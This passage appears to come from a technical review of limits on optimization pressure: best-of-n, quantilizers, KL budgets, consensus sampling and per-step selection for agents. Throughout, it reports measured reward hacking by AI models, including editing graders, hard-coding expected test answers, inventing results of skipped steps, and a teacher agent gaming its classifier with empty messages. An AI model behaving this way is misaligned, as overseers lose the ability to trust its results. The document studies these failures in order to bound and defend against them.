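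If a scorer orders 1% of pairs wrongly, a quantilizer with M = 9 and 900 candidates wins about 94% of comparisons according to the scorer, so its true win rate is at least 85%. The guarantee for best-of-9 is 81%.

Even so, Sriraman and Block defend best-of-n, which with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee. To show that no method can do much better, they construct a case in which the only good outputs form a small set with probability at most ε, and the scorer gives every output the same mark, so the scores don't help locate that set. Any selection method leaves at least half of the reference policy's outputs no more than twice as likely as before. The good set could lie in that half, in which case the method returns a good output at most 2ε of the time, while a target policy might do so M × ε of the time.

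They expect best-of-n to remain the standard choice when nobody needs the guarantee to hold as N grows, because the quantilizer performs similarly in their analysis and adds a setting to tune. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

Sriraman and Block's defence of best-of-n depends on measuring quality by win rate, which counts a catastrophic output as one lost comparison, the same as an output slightly worse than its rival. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* found best-of-n suboptimal because it measured average true quality, and its hard cases involve rare outputs with extreme values, which barely change a win rate. Sriraman and Block themselves show that even a scorer with a small ε can lead to large losses in average quality. Their defence therefore doesn't address the costs in Taylor's theorem, where a single output may be ruinous.

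The win rate also changes the verdict on the chi-squared rule, which makes an output likelier in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Sriraman and Block prove that this rule can fall short of the target by any multiple of the quantilizer's shortfall. Here is an example of their type, with invented numbers:

| Output | Chance under reference policy | Proxy score | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|
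| Spurious | 1% | 1.0 | Worst |
| Good | 19% | 0.1 | Best |
| Ordinary | 80% | 0 | Middle |

A quantilizer with M = 5 returns the good output 95% of the time and the spurious one 5%, for a win rate of 86%. At its best setting, the chi-squared rule wins only 59% of the time, because the spurious output's score is ten times as high and the rule still returns that output 34% of the time. The difference between the two methods depends on this misleading gap between the scores. If the operators convert the scores to percentiles first, the chi-squared rule's win rate rises to about 85%, nearly the same as the quantilizer's.

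The quantilizer's guarantee weakens when a benchmark compares the system with a strong outside model instead of its own reference policy, as benchmarks often do. The error terms grow with M, the largest density ratio between the outside model and the reference policy, and the 1/N term becomes the square root of M/N. With M = 10 and N = 1,000 candidates, that term is 0.1 instead of 0.001. The outside model's answers may cluster around the quantilizer's cutoff score, so a small error in the cutoff can change many comparisons.

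### When hidden effects can also be good

Taylor's guarantee applies when everything the proxy score omits is harmful or neutral. Carey considers the case where some omitted effects are benefits. He writes true performance as the score plus a hidden term, and assumes that this term lowers the reference policy's average performance by at most k. His reference policy comes from human demonstrations. If the hidden term is never positive, the quantilizer's average loss from it is at most k/q, which is Taylor's bound. If outputs can have hidden benefits of up to c, the limit rises to k/q + c × (1 − q)/q. With q = 0.1 and both k and c equal to 1, the limit rises from 10 to 19, because benefits in some demonstrations can offset larger harms in others.

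The quantilizer loses its advantage if hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits do not. Taking the top-scoring output then guarantees at least as much as quantilizing, because the harm any output can do is limited. Imitating the demonstrations may guarantee more than either, depending on the size of the limit and of k. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, imitation is the only policy with any guarantee.

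In *When to use quantilization*, Carey judges that fully autonomous agents belong in this last group, because their actions can have large and complicated effects, both good and bad. For narrower tasks, he thinks Taylor's assumption might hold if performing modestly better than a human is enough, if humans convey everything important through either the score or their demonstrations, and if the system does not lose the rare, very large benefits that humans produce. The scores must also rise enough towards the top to justify the added risk. When they are nearly flat, a smaller q multiplies the hidden harm and gains almost nothing, so imitation is better.

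### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that leads an optimizer astray.

| Task | True goal | Proxy score | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive a car out of a valley quickly | How far right the car is | 901 |
| Hopper | Keep a simulated robot upright and moving forward | How far the robot leans forward at the ankle | 3,835 |
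| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points | 380 |

He ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. For comparison, he trained one network to imitate all the demonstrations and used reinforcement learning to train another agent to maximize the proxy score. He did five training runs for each quantilizer setting.

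In all three tasks, the optimizers scored highly on the proxy but poorly on the true goal. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers beat the optimizers in every task.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger fractions did only a little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true only when the baselines are the reinforcement learning agents.

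The results also don't match the theory. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. But the clearest gain came in Hopper, where no guarantee applies. Carey found that people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better on the true goal, so the top-ranked demonstrations were better examples.

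Small samples probably hurt the other two tasks. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network. Carey notes that his quantilizers only approximate the rule, since they learn from a sample of demonstrations and copy it imperfectly. An operator who draws candidates from a language model and keeps the top N/M avoids both problems, because the model is the reference policy and the system returns its outputs unchanged.

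## What the limits assume about the reference policy

The limits in the previous sections depend on the reference policy's rate of harm. A quantilizer with a ratio cap of 10 returns a bad output at most ten times as often as the reference policy, which is reassuring if the reference policy does so once in 100,000 runs. If the reference policy cheats in 5% of runs, the cap allows the quantilizer to cheat in up to half of them. Best-of-10 has the same ratio cap and a slightly lower limit, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A KL budget of 2 nats would let the rate rise to 82%.

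### When the top scorers are mostly harmful

How close a system comes to its limit depends on what else the reference policy produces near the top of the ranking. Suppose a patch scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and 5% of an agent's patches pass by cheating. On an easy task, another 30% pass honestly. A quantilizer with a cap of 10 breaks ties at random among the passing patches, so about 14% of its choices are cheats. On a hard task, only 1% pass honestly. The top tenth then contains all the cheats, the few honest passes and some failing patches, so half of its choices are cheats.

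In the toy case, an intermediate fraction gave the best results. On some tasks no fraction works, because only harmful outputs score well.

One alternative is to choose at random among outputs that score within, say, 10% of the best possible score. This rule never returns a failing patch, but on the hard task 83% of its choices are cheats. It also has no ratio cap, so if one output in a million comes within 10% of the top score, the rule makes such outputs a million times more likely.

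A better remedy is to make sure that safe outputs can reach the top score. For example, designers could ask a system for one paperclip, give no credit for a second, and provide the steel and tools. Many harmless plans would then reach the top score, and a plan chosen at random from the top scorers would probably be harmless. The designers must know in advance that a safe plan exists, which is easier for making a paperclip than for fixing a bug that nobody has fixed.

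### Harms too large to multiply

A fixed multiplier may also be too loose a limit when the possible harm is enormous. For a harm that no benefit could justify, a cap of 10 seems no better than a cap of 1,000.

Anyone who runs the reference policy has already accepted some of this risk. Under a cap of 10, one selected run carries at most the expected harm of ten ordinary runs. An operator willing to run the model ten times as often without selection therefore has little reason to reject the cap on these grounds. If the operator would be unwilling to do that, the model itself is the thing to worry about.

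This reply works only if the operator can estimate the underlying rate fairly well. The rate of a harm that has never occurred in testing may be far higher than the operator assumes, and the cap multiplies that error too.

### Quantilizers as optimizers with a short message

A more theoretical objection is that a q-quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can only choose strategies of about log₂(1/q) bits, or 10 bits when q = 1/1,024. The argument depends on a reference policy that writes random bits and runs them as a program, so any particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,024 draws.

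The best 10-bit program then has at least 1/1,024 of the probability, so every output in the quantilizer's top 1/1,024 scores at least as well as that program. Conversely, an optimizer can give the position of a good output in a pseudo-random list of draws from the reference policy. An output in the top 1/1,024 will usually appear within the first few thousand draws, and its position takes little more than 10 bits to write. Each system can therefore match the other's score, give or take a constant number of bits. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea, so according to the objection, quantilizers fail too.

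The argument establishes little about small caps. A cap of 10 corresponds to 3.3 bits, which the unspecified constant could easily exceed. More importantly, the harm a short message can do depends on what the messages mean. An optimizer that can only pick one of 1,024 random draws is best-of-1,024, which has the same ratio cap as the quantilizer. An optimizer that can run any 10-bit program is more dangerous if some of those programs are disastrous and the reference policy would almost never produce them.

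The equivalence holds only if the reference policy gives every short strategy a probability of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the strategy's length. A policy that imitates careful people might seem to clearly fail this condition.

### Why a close copy of a safe person may not be safe

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a learned imitator may share this weakness. Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes a backup, but an imitator does so 1% of the time because it hasn't seen enough data to rule out deletion. The imitator is still a good copy, since the engineer's KL divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. But a policy identical to the imitator has infinite divergence from the engineer, despite having zero divergence from the imitator. Selection from the imitator with a ratio cap of 10 could raise the deletion rate to 10%.

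Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that considers every computable pattern of behaviour, gives more initial weight to patterns with short programs, and updates on a record of what the trusted people did.

1. Take any pattern that the learner considers possible, such as "act like this careful person".
2. Build a second pattern that is identical until some event that has never happened before, and pursues the highest score from then on.
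3. The second pattern's program is longer by a fixed number of bits, enough to describe the event, the goal and a search for good plans. If that takes 30 bits, the pattern starts with about a billionth of the first one's weight.
4. Until the event happens, the two patterns predict exactly the same actions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.

After a simple event that has never happened before, the learner still gives roughly a one-in-a-billion chance to ruthless score-seeking, however careful the people it learned from were. An agent that switches to that behaviour adds at most about 21 nats of KL divergence over the rest of its existence. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the safe budget therefore grows more slowly with training data than any computable function that tends to infinity.

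The theorem is a bigger problem for a KL budget than for a ratio cap. If the learner gives the bad behaviour a chance of one in a billion, a ratio cap of 16 over the same period allows at most 16 in a billion. But the theorem gives only a minimum for the learner's chance, and a real model may give a particular simple behaviour a much higher one.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by an unmodified copy of Mixtral. A separate classifier scored the student's replies, and the agent received full reward for a positive reply and half for a neutral one. A penalty on divergence proved hard to tune because the agent either found a high-reward strategy that outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. The researchers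 therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which counted as neutral, and the two could exchange many of these. The agent's first few empty messages used much of its budget, but after that Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so further ones used almost none of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original model's conversations above those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

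A budget of 10 nats lets a policy do with certainty what the reference policy does once in about 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. With the total budget fixed at 20 nats, a larger share of the teacher's messages were empty in longer conversations, so a low divergence per word gives little reassurance.

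The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern with little divergence from it. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't test whether the highest-scoring strategies are generally simple. Only seven agents were trained, and one of the 10-nat agents was discarded because it had learned too little. The budgets are also large by run-time standards, since best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach 10 nats.

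### Reference policies that training has already optimized

Few deployed models are trained only to imitate. Developers usually train them further to raise a score, and can train the effect of best-of-n into the weights. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model so that a single draw resembles the winner of a best-of-n selection, which avoids drawing n candidates at run time.

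Iterated best-of-n training repeats a small n instead of choosing a large one. Taking the best of two draws from a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to taking the best of four original draws. If each round copied its target exactly, ten rounds of best-of-2 training would therefore give best-of-1,024, and the cap on the probability ratio to the original model would double every round. Because each round compares the model with a recent version of itself, a small n per round does not limit the total n relative to the original model.

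The model in use may already have been trained to reproduce best-of-1,024 sampling from an original model. If an operator then draws 16 candidates and keeps the best, no output becomes more than 16 times as likely as under the model in use, and the divergence from that model is at most 1.84 nats. Measured from the original model, with the same scorer in both stages, the result is equivalent to best-of-16,384 sampling, with a divergence of about 8.7 nats.

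With the toy scorer, the original reference policy has an average true quality of 0.475, and best-of-4 raises that to 0.705. Suppose the developers first train the model with three rounds of best-of-2 on the same scorer. A single draw from the trained model then has an average quality of 0.711, but best-of-4 lowers it to 0.464, because selection in training and at run time together amounts to best-of-32. The trained model does best with one candidate at run time. An operator who found that four worked well before the training could not tell from the sample count that four is now too many.

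The limits still hold for the trained model, but the multiplier now applies to that model's rate of bad outputs, not the original model's. If the original model produced an exploit once in 1,000 draws, and the scorer ranked it above everything else, the exploit would appear in 0.8% of draws after three rounds of training and 64% after ten.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models in which the second model was the first with more reasoning training. They tested the models in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a file describing one of the tasks was empty, and the prompt said that an automatic check would look only for an answer in the right format. A model exploited the check if it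 invented an answer without mentioning the empty file.

The second model exploited its instructions more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in other settings. Coding tasks are common in this kind of training, which may explain the difference.

A run-time setting can also change the reference policy. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, all six models tested exploited their instructions more often on average, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. An exploitation rate measured at low effort may therefore be too low for the same system at high effort, even with the same number of candidates.

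### How often models exploit graders without selection

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often models use exploits without retries, which is the rate that the limits multiply. He gave 13 models ordinary tools and multi-step tasks such as searching logs, repairing data and speeding up programs. Software checked the record of each run for exploits, such as editing the grader, copying answers from its files or inventing the results of a skipped step.

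Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but got mostly supervised training, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models differ in all of their training after the base model, so Thaman does not attribute the entire gap to reinforcement learning.

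Exploit rates rose when the honest solution became harder and the available exploits stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, and OpenAI's o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. A change of that size in a single model can be due to chance, but no model's rate fell.

How often a model exploits its grader can depend as much on the task as on the model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that o3 exploited the grader more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST, a set of general software tasks. On RE-Bench the model could see the entire scoring function, which may have made the function easier to bypass. METR counted exploits in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, including all 21 attempts at one task.

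The next table applies the limit 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ to these rates. The results are the highest rates at which selection could return an exploit, reached if the scorer always prefers exploits.

| Reference policy | Tasks | Runs with an exploit | Limit for best-of-4 | Limit for best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Thaman, standard | 0.6% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Thaman, hard | 1.8% | 7% | 25% |
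| o3 | Thaman, standard | 11.8% | 39% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Thaman, standard | 13.9% | 45% | 91% |
| o3 | RE-Bench | 30.4% | 77% | 99.7% |

The limits are averages over each set of tasks, and the limit for a single task can be much worse. For a model that exploits its grader as often as the last three do, a best-of-16 cap guarantees almost no protection, so any protection must come from the scorer.

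Newer models do not reliably cheat less on coding tests. *EvilGenie* found that Anthropic's reasoning models gamed tests less over time, but three commercial coding agents hard-coded the expected answers in 22% to 44% of its few ambiguous problems. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which alters coding tasks so that only cheating can pass the tests, found that stronger models generally cheat more. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

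In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), 22 models tried to cheat on an average of 33.0% of 23 offensive hacking tasks. Of the 210 attempts that passed, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating. The 37.1% is the share that matters for a retry loop, and it arose without any selection. Ordinary office work may bring out less cheating, because looking for a way around the rules is close to the skill that hacking exercises test.

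### Safer reference policies

A lower exploit rate helps as much as a tighter cap. Thaman reran his tasks with protected grading files, strict checks on each step and less access to files that the task didn't require. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. At an exploit rate of 6.5%, a ratio cap of 4 allows exploits in up to 26% of selected outputs. At 0.8%, an operator could raise the cap to 32 and keep about the same limit. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

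Instructions help less reliably. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to use a particular exploit, or letting it give up on a task, substantially reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every model of the trusted person that is still plausible given the evidence, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three plausible models put the chance of deleting a backup at 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator's chance is zero. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the true model of the person is among those kept, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic system, and an optimizer built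 on it would sometimes have to stop and ask a person for help.

*Consensus sampling* applies a similar idea to existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that an operator has k models and believes that at least s are safe, but doesn't know which.

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate how likely each of the k models was to produce that output.
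3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest likelihoods divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they assign probabilities of 1.0%, 0.9% and 0.8% to an output, the procedure accepts it 94% of the time. If one model assigns an output a probability of 50% and the other two assign it one in a million, the procedure accepts it about six times in a million.

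The chance of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever the others do. With three models, s = 2 and R = 4, the limit is 0.4% if the two safest models each produce harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, even if the third always does. Picking one of the three at random would return a harmful output about 33% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the result is the same as if the safe models had written R drafts and the untrusted models had helped decide which one to return, or whether to return nothing. That is a choice among R + 1 options, so even hostile models could convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits through it, or 4 bits if R is 15.

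However, the procedure may return no answer. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 20%, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9 to the power R, or 35% when R is 10. An overlap of 20% means that the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.2. Separately trained models may hardly overlap on long texts, because each spreads its probability over different wordings. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

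The image experiment avoided this problem. Two sources were ordinary draws from the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, the procedure never returned a picture with a hidden number, and by R = 4 it always returned something. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as 12%.

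Consensus also can't remove a fault that the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models. Grader exploits may be more like jailbreaks, since 11 of Thaman's 13 models used them at least occasionally on standard tasks. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the protection as partial and proposes a version of consensus sampling that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed draws and identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task.

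An operator could use consensus sampling as the reference policy and then select among its outputs by score. The two multipliers are multiplied together, so with R = 4 and four candidates, the chance of returning a harmful output is at most 4 × 4 = 16 times the average for the safest models. If that average is 0.1%, the limit is 1.6%.

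## Limits over many decisions in one task

The limits described so far apply to a single selection, but when an agent works on a bug for 40 steps, the system can select many times. It can let the agent finish several runs and keep the best one. Or it can draw several candidates for each step, keep the best and continue from there, as the simulated robots in the earlier experiment did each time they replanned.

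A system can select among whole runs only if it can discard the effects of the runs it rejects. This is easy when the agent works in a copy of a code repository, but an email to a customer cannot be undone. Without a simulator, an agent that acts directly on the world can only choose among candidate actions before taking each one.

### How the limits combine

The probability of a run is the probability of its first step, times the probability of the second step given the first, and so on, so the density ratio of a whole run is the product of the ratios at its steps. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The run's divergence is therefore the sum of the divergences of its steps, a result called the chain rule for KL divergence.

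Best-of-4 over whole 40-step runs adds at most 0.64 nats of divergence and has a ratio cap of 4. Best-of-4 at every step adds up to 0.64 nats per step, or 25 nats in total, and its ratio cap for a complete run is 4⁴⁰, about 10²⁴. Best-of-n over whole runs would have to compare about 300 billion runs to reach the same total divergence. Both methods generate 160 steps, so an operator who tracks only compute use will not notice the difference.

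The effect of the multiplication depends on how many unlikely steps a harm requires. The table gives the highest rate each method allows for each of three invented harms, assuming that earlier steps do not affect the chance of a bad step.

| Harm | Reference policy | Best-of-4 over whole runs | Best-of-4 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad step, with a 0.01% chance at each of the 40 steps | 0.40% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
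| Five particular steps, each with a 1% chance | 1 in 10 billion | 4 in 10 billion | 950 in 10 billion |
| Five or more bad steps anywhere in the run, each with a 1% chance | 0.005% | 0.02% | 2% |

The one-step harm has the same limit under both methods, because each generates 160 steps and any of them could be the bad one. For the five-step harm, best-of-4 raises the chance of each step from 1% to at most 3.9%. The five increases multiply to a factor of about 950, but the chance of the harm is still only about 1 in 10 million. The last row is more worrying because the agent has many ways to combine the bad steps, and selection at every step can turn a rare accident into one that happens in 1 run in 50.

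The fourfold limit on one-step harms fails if earlier choices change the odds of the harm. Suppose an agent deletes files only when it has administrator rights. If selection makes it four times as likely to request those rights, and four times as likely to delete files once it has them, deletions become sixteen times as likely. A harm that looks like one step may therefore need to be counted as two.

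Reaching these limits requires a scorer that favours every bad step in the sequence. A scorer that accurately predicts how well the reference policy would finish from each point gives the first of the five steps almost no credit, because the reference policy would complete the other four only once in 100 million attempts. It gives the later steps more credit. A scorer that uses another standard, such as how many files the agent has read, could favour the early steps by accident.

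The protection in the table comes from the ratio cap of 4 at each step. The total divergence is a poor guide to it. A policy allowed 25 nats in total, with no limit on individual steps, could carry out the five-step harm every time, because that takes only ln(10 billion) ≈ 23 nats.

### Why a few candidates per step can replace many runs

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two methods in a simplified model. A run consists of independent steps, each step has a score between 0 and 1, and the run's score is the average of its step scores. Nearly all long runs score close to the overall average, just as a long series of coin tosses nearly always has about half heads, so the number of whole runs needed to find one well above average grows exponentially with run length.

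Suppose each step succeeds half the time. Best-of-2 at each step raises the success rate to 75%, however long the run is. Without selection, at least 75% of steps succeed in only about 1 in 900 runs of 40 steps, and in about 1 in 230,000 runs of 80 steps.

Selecting at each step instead of among whole runs reduces computation but lowers divergence only a little. In the 40-step example, best-of-2 at every step uses 5.2 nats, while retrying whole runs until one reaches 75% uses 6.8 nats and gives a slightly higher average. The paper proves that if a system could sample exactly from the KL-optimal policy, working step by step and working on whole runs would give the same score for the same divergence. A cap on n limits whole-run search partly because good long runs take many samples to find, and selecting at every step removes that obstacle.

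The paper acknowledges that the steps of real language-model output are not independent and that real scores are almost never sums. Step-level selection also needs a scorer that can judge unfinished work, and it uses that scorer far more often. Choosing among four candidates at each of 40 steps takes 160 scores, instead of the 4 needed to choose among four finished outputs.

### Blockwise best-of-n

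A compromise is to select among candidates every few dozen words. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, draw several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keep the one with the highest score and repeat until the answer is complete. They score the unfinished text with a *prefix scorer*, a model trained to predict the final score the answer would get if the reference policy wrote the rest. This method, *blockwise best-of-n*, lets a service show the user each block once it is chosen, whereas ordinary best-of-n has to finish every candidate first.

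Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-n is at most (ln n − (n − 1)/n) times the average number of blocks in the answers the system produces after selection. If the scorer favours long answers, selection raises that average and therefore the bound. The same would happen with an agent whose scorer favours longer runs.

Mudgal and colleagues first tested the method with response length as the score, which ruled out overoptimization because length was what they wanted to increase. Blockwise selection with six candidates produced about the same length and divergence as ordinary best-of-50. The formula can explain this because it gives similar limits on KL divergence: 2.88 nats for best-of-6 over three blocks and 2.93 for best-of-50. But the ratio cap is 6³, or 216, for the blockwise method and 50 for the ordinary one, so similar KL divergence does not mean equal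 protection against rare outputs.

With learned scorers, the blockwise method did not match the trade-off of ordinary best-of-n on helpful and harmless dialogue or on summaries of online posts. The prefix scorer picked the preferred dialogue response in 63% of test pairs, against 71% for the reward model that ordinary best-of-n used. Smaller blocks generally made the trade-off worse on the dialogue task. Of these three tasks, only the length task supports the claim by Beirami and colleagues that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs with a tenth as many samples.

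In another experiment, Mudgal and colleagues started from a model already trained on human preferences, which had diverged about 2.5 nats from the original model. Blockwise best-of-8 added about 2.5 nats more. The combination performed about as well as blockwise best-of-32 applied to the original model, at a similar total divergence. If a developer reported only the sample counts, 8 and 32, the two systems would look different, although both had diverged by about 5 nats. A sample count measures optimization pressure only if the developer also reports how often the system selects among samples and which model it starts from.

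### Quantilizers for sequences of decisions

A quantilizer's ratio caps multiply across steps in the same way, so a cap of 10 at each of 40 steps becomes a cap of 10⁴⁰ for the run. Ranking whole runs and choosing from the top tenth keeps the cap at 10, but the system must generate many runs. *Quantilal control* offers another approach for tasks small enough to describe completely.

It treats the task as a finite *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Every state has a proxy reward and a hidden penalty. The operators know only that penalties are never negative and average at most 1 under the reference policy. They look for the policy with the highest average proxy reward minus η times the average penalty, assuming the worst penalties consistent with what they know.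 Here η is the weight they put on hidden harm.

As with a single choice, the worst case puts the whole penalty where the ratio is largest, here on the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor compared with the reference policy. The guaranteed value of a policy is therefore

average reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in any one state).

Suppose the reference policy spends 2% of its time connected to a live customer database, and a new policy spends 10% there. If no other state has a higher ratio, the new policy's ratio is 5. With η at 0.05, the new policy loses 0.25, and the reference policy, whose ratio is 1, loses 0.05. The new policy is worth adopting only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.20.

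The ratio depends on which states the agent visits, not on the exact path it takes to reach them. An unusual sequence of harmless steps therefore does not raise the ratio if it leads to ordinary states. If five unlikely steps lead to a state that the reference policy almost never reaches, the ratio for that state reflects their combined effect.

This method assumes that each state's penalty depends on that state alone and that penalties add up over time. Five bank transfers might each be harmless but together empty an account. The penalties don't reflect this combined harm unless the state records the running total. Designers can include the whole history in the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the task.

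If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, some optimal policy looks only at the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose its actions at random. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, finds the best guaranteed value in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. An algorithm can then find the policy by going through the actions in each state and testing repeatedly how much probability it can commit to each one without lowering that value.

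For a language-model agent, the state is the whole transcript, so there are far too many states for this algorithm, and nobody knows the probabilities of moving between them. Operators could still use the central idea as a measurement by sorting situations into a few dozen types, such as "has production access" or "has edited a test", and comparing how often the agent reaches each type with and without selection.

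### A fixed share or a running account

Suppose operators allow 5 nats of divergence over 40 steps. An equal split gives each step 0.125 nats, which is too little even for best-of-2, which can diverge by up to 0.19 nats. A running account adds 0.125 nats at each step and carries forward whatever the agent does not use. The agent could then use best-of-2 at 25 steps or best-of-4 at seven, and take a single draw at the rest.

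*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) develops both versions for a different problem, stopping a language model from reproducing copyrighted text. The reference policy is a weaker "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text, and a stronger "risky" model may have memorized protected books. At each token, the system mixes the two models' probabilities to come as close as possible to the risky model without exceeding that token's allowance of KL divergence from the safe one.

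With a fixed share, the allowance is always k, the total budget K divided by the maximum length. This wastes budget wherever the two models already agree. With a running account, the allowance at token number t is

t × k − (divergence spent so far) − (starting debt),

or zero if the result is negative. He and colleagues prove that both versions keep the total within K.

The starting debt depends on the prompt. The system finds the prompt tokens to which the risky model gave much higher probability than the safe model did, which suggests memorization, and averages the largest of these gaps in log-probability. If k is 0.1 and the debt is 2 nats, the first 20 tokens of the answer come from the safe model alone. An agent's operators could similarly start a task with a smaller budget if the task resembles ones on which the model has cheated.

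A total KL budget works well against verbatim copying, because copying takes many unlikely steps. If the safe model gives a 200-token passage a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, a budget of 20 nats limits the chance of copying it to about 5%. The same budget would give almost no protection against a harm that takes only one step.

Dividing the divergence budget unevenly across decisions can increase the gain a great deal. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole text over many passes, and adjusts their internal activity at each pass to bring out a chosen attribute. For small adjustments, the gain is proportional to the size of the adjustment and the KL divergence to its square, so the gain grows with the square root of the budget. Suppose that the same adjustment adds the same KL divergence at each of 40 passes, but only four passes affect the attribute. Equal adjustments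 use nine-tenths of the budget on the 36 passes that have no effect. Using the whole budget on the other four raises the gain by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Saving unused budget is risky because a single step could then use all of it. A balance of 5 nats would allow best-of-400 at one step, which could make a one-step harm up to 400 times as likely. A fixed share per step prevents this. Operators who use a running account can get the same protection by also capping the number of candidates at each step.

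Operators can also budget the density ratio by counting each best-of-n selection as ln n. He and colleagues show that their guarantee also holds for this stricter measure. A ratio cap of 16 over a run allows best-of-2 at four steps, best-of-4 at two or best-of-16 at one. Divided equally over 40 steps, it allows a ratio of only 1.07 at each. A retry loop should count as the maximum number of attempts allowed, even if the first one succeeds, because the cap on its density ratio depends on that maximum.

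### Accounts for language-model agents

Recent systems for agents keep similar running totals, but of computation or harm rather than divergence. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) gives a search agent one budget for tool calls and another for the text it writes. The agent takes its remaining budget into account when choosing each action. After the search, a second rule decides whether to replace the agent's basic answer with a new one, and limits the average loss from replacing a better answer with a worse one. Improvements elsewhere do not offset these losses. If answers are either right or wrong, a limit of 0.02 means the system may replace a correct answer with a wrong one in at most 2% of tasks.

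*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) counts safety costs against a budget. Before each step, the system estimates the risk of rare, severe outcomes and compares it with the remaining budget. If the estimate is lower, the agent takes the step. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops. If the estimate is higher, the system draws another action and checks that one.

The last rule is a retry loop, so it makes every action that passes the check more likely, including dangerous ones that the risk estimate wrongly clears. The safety account leaves out this added risk because each cleared action has a low estimated risk. Operators would also need to limit the number of redraws.

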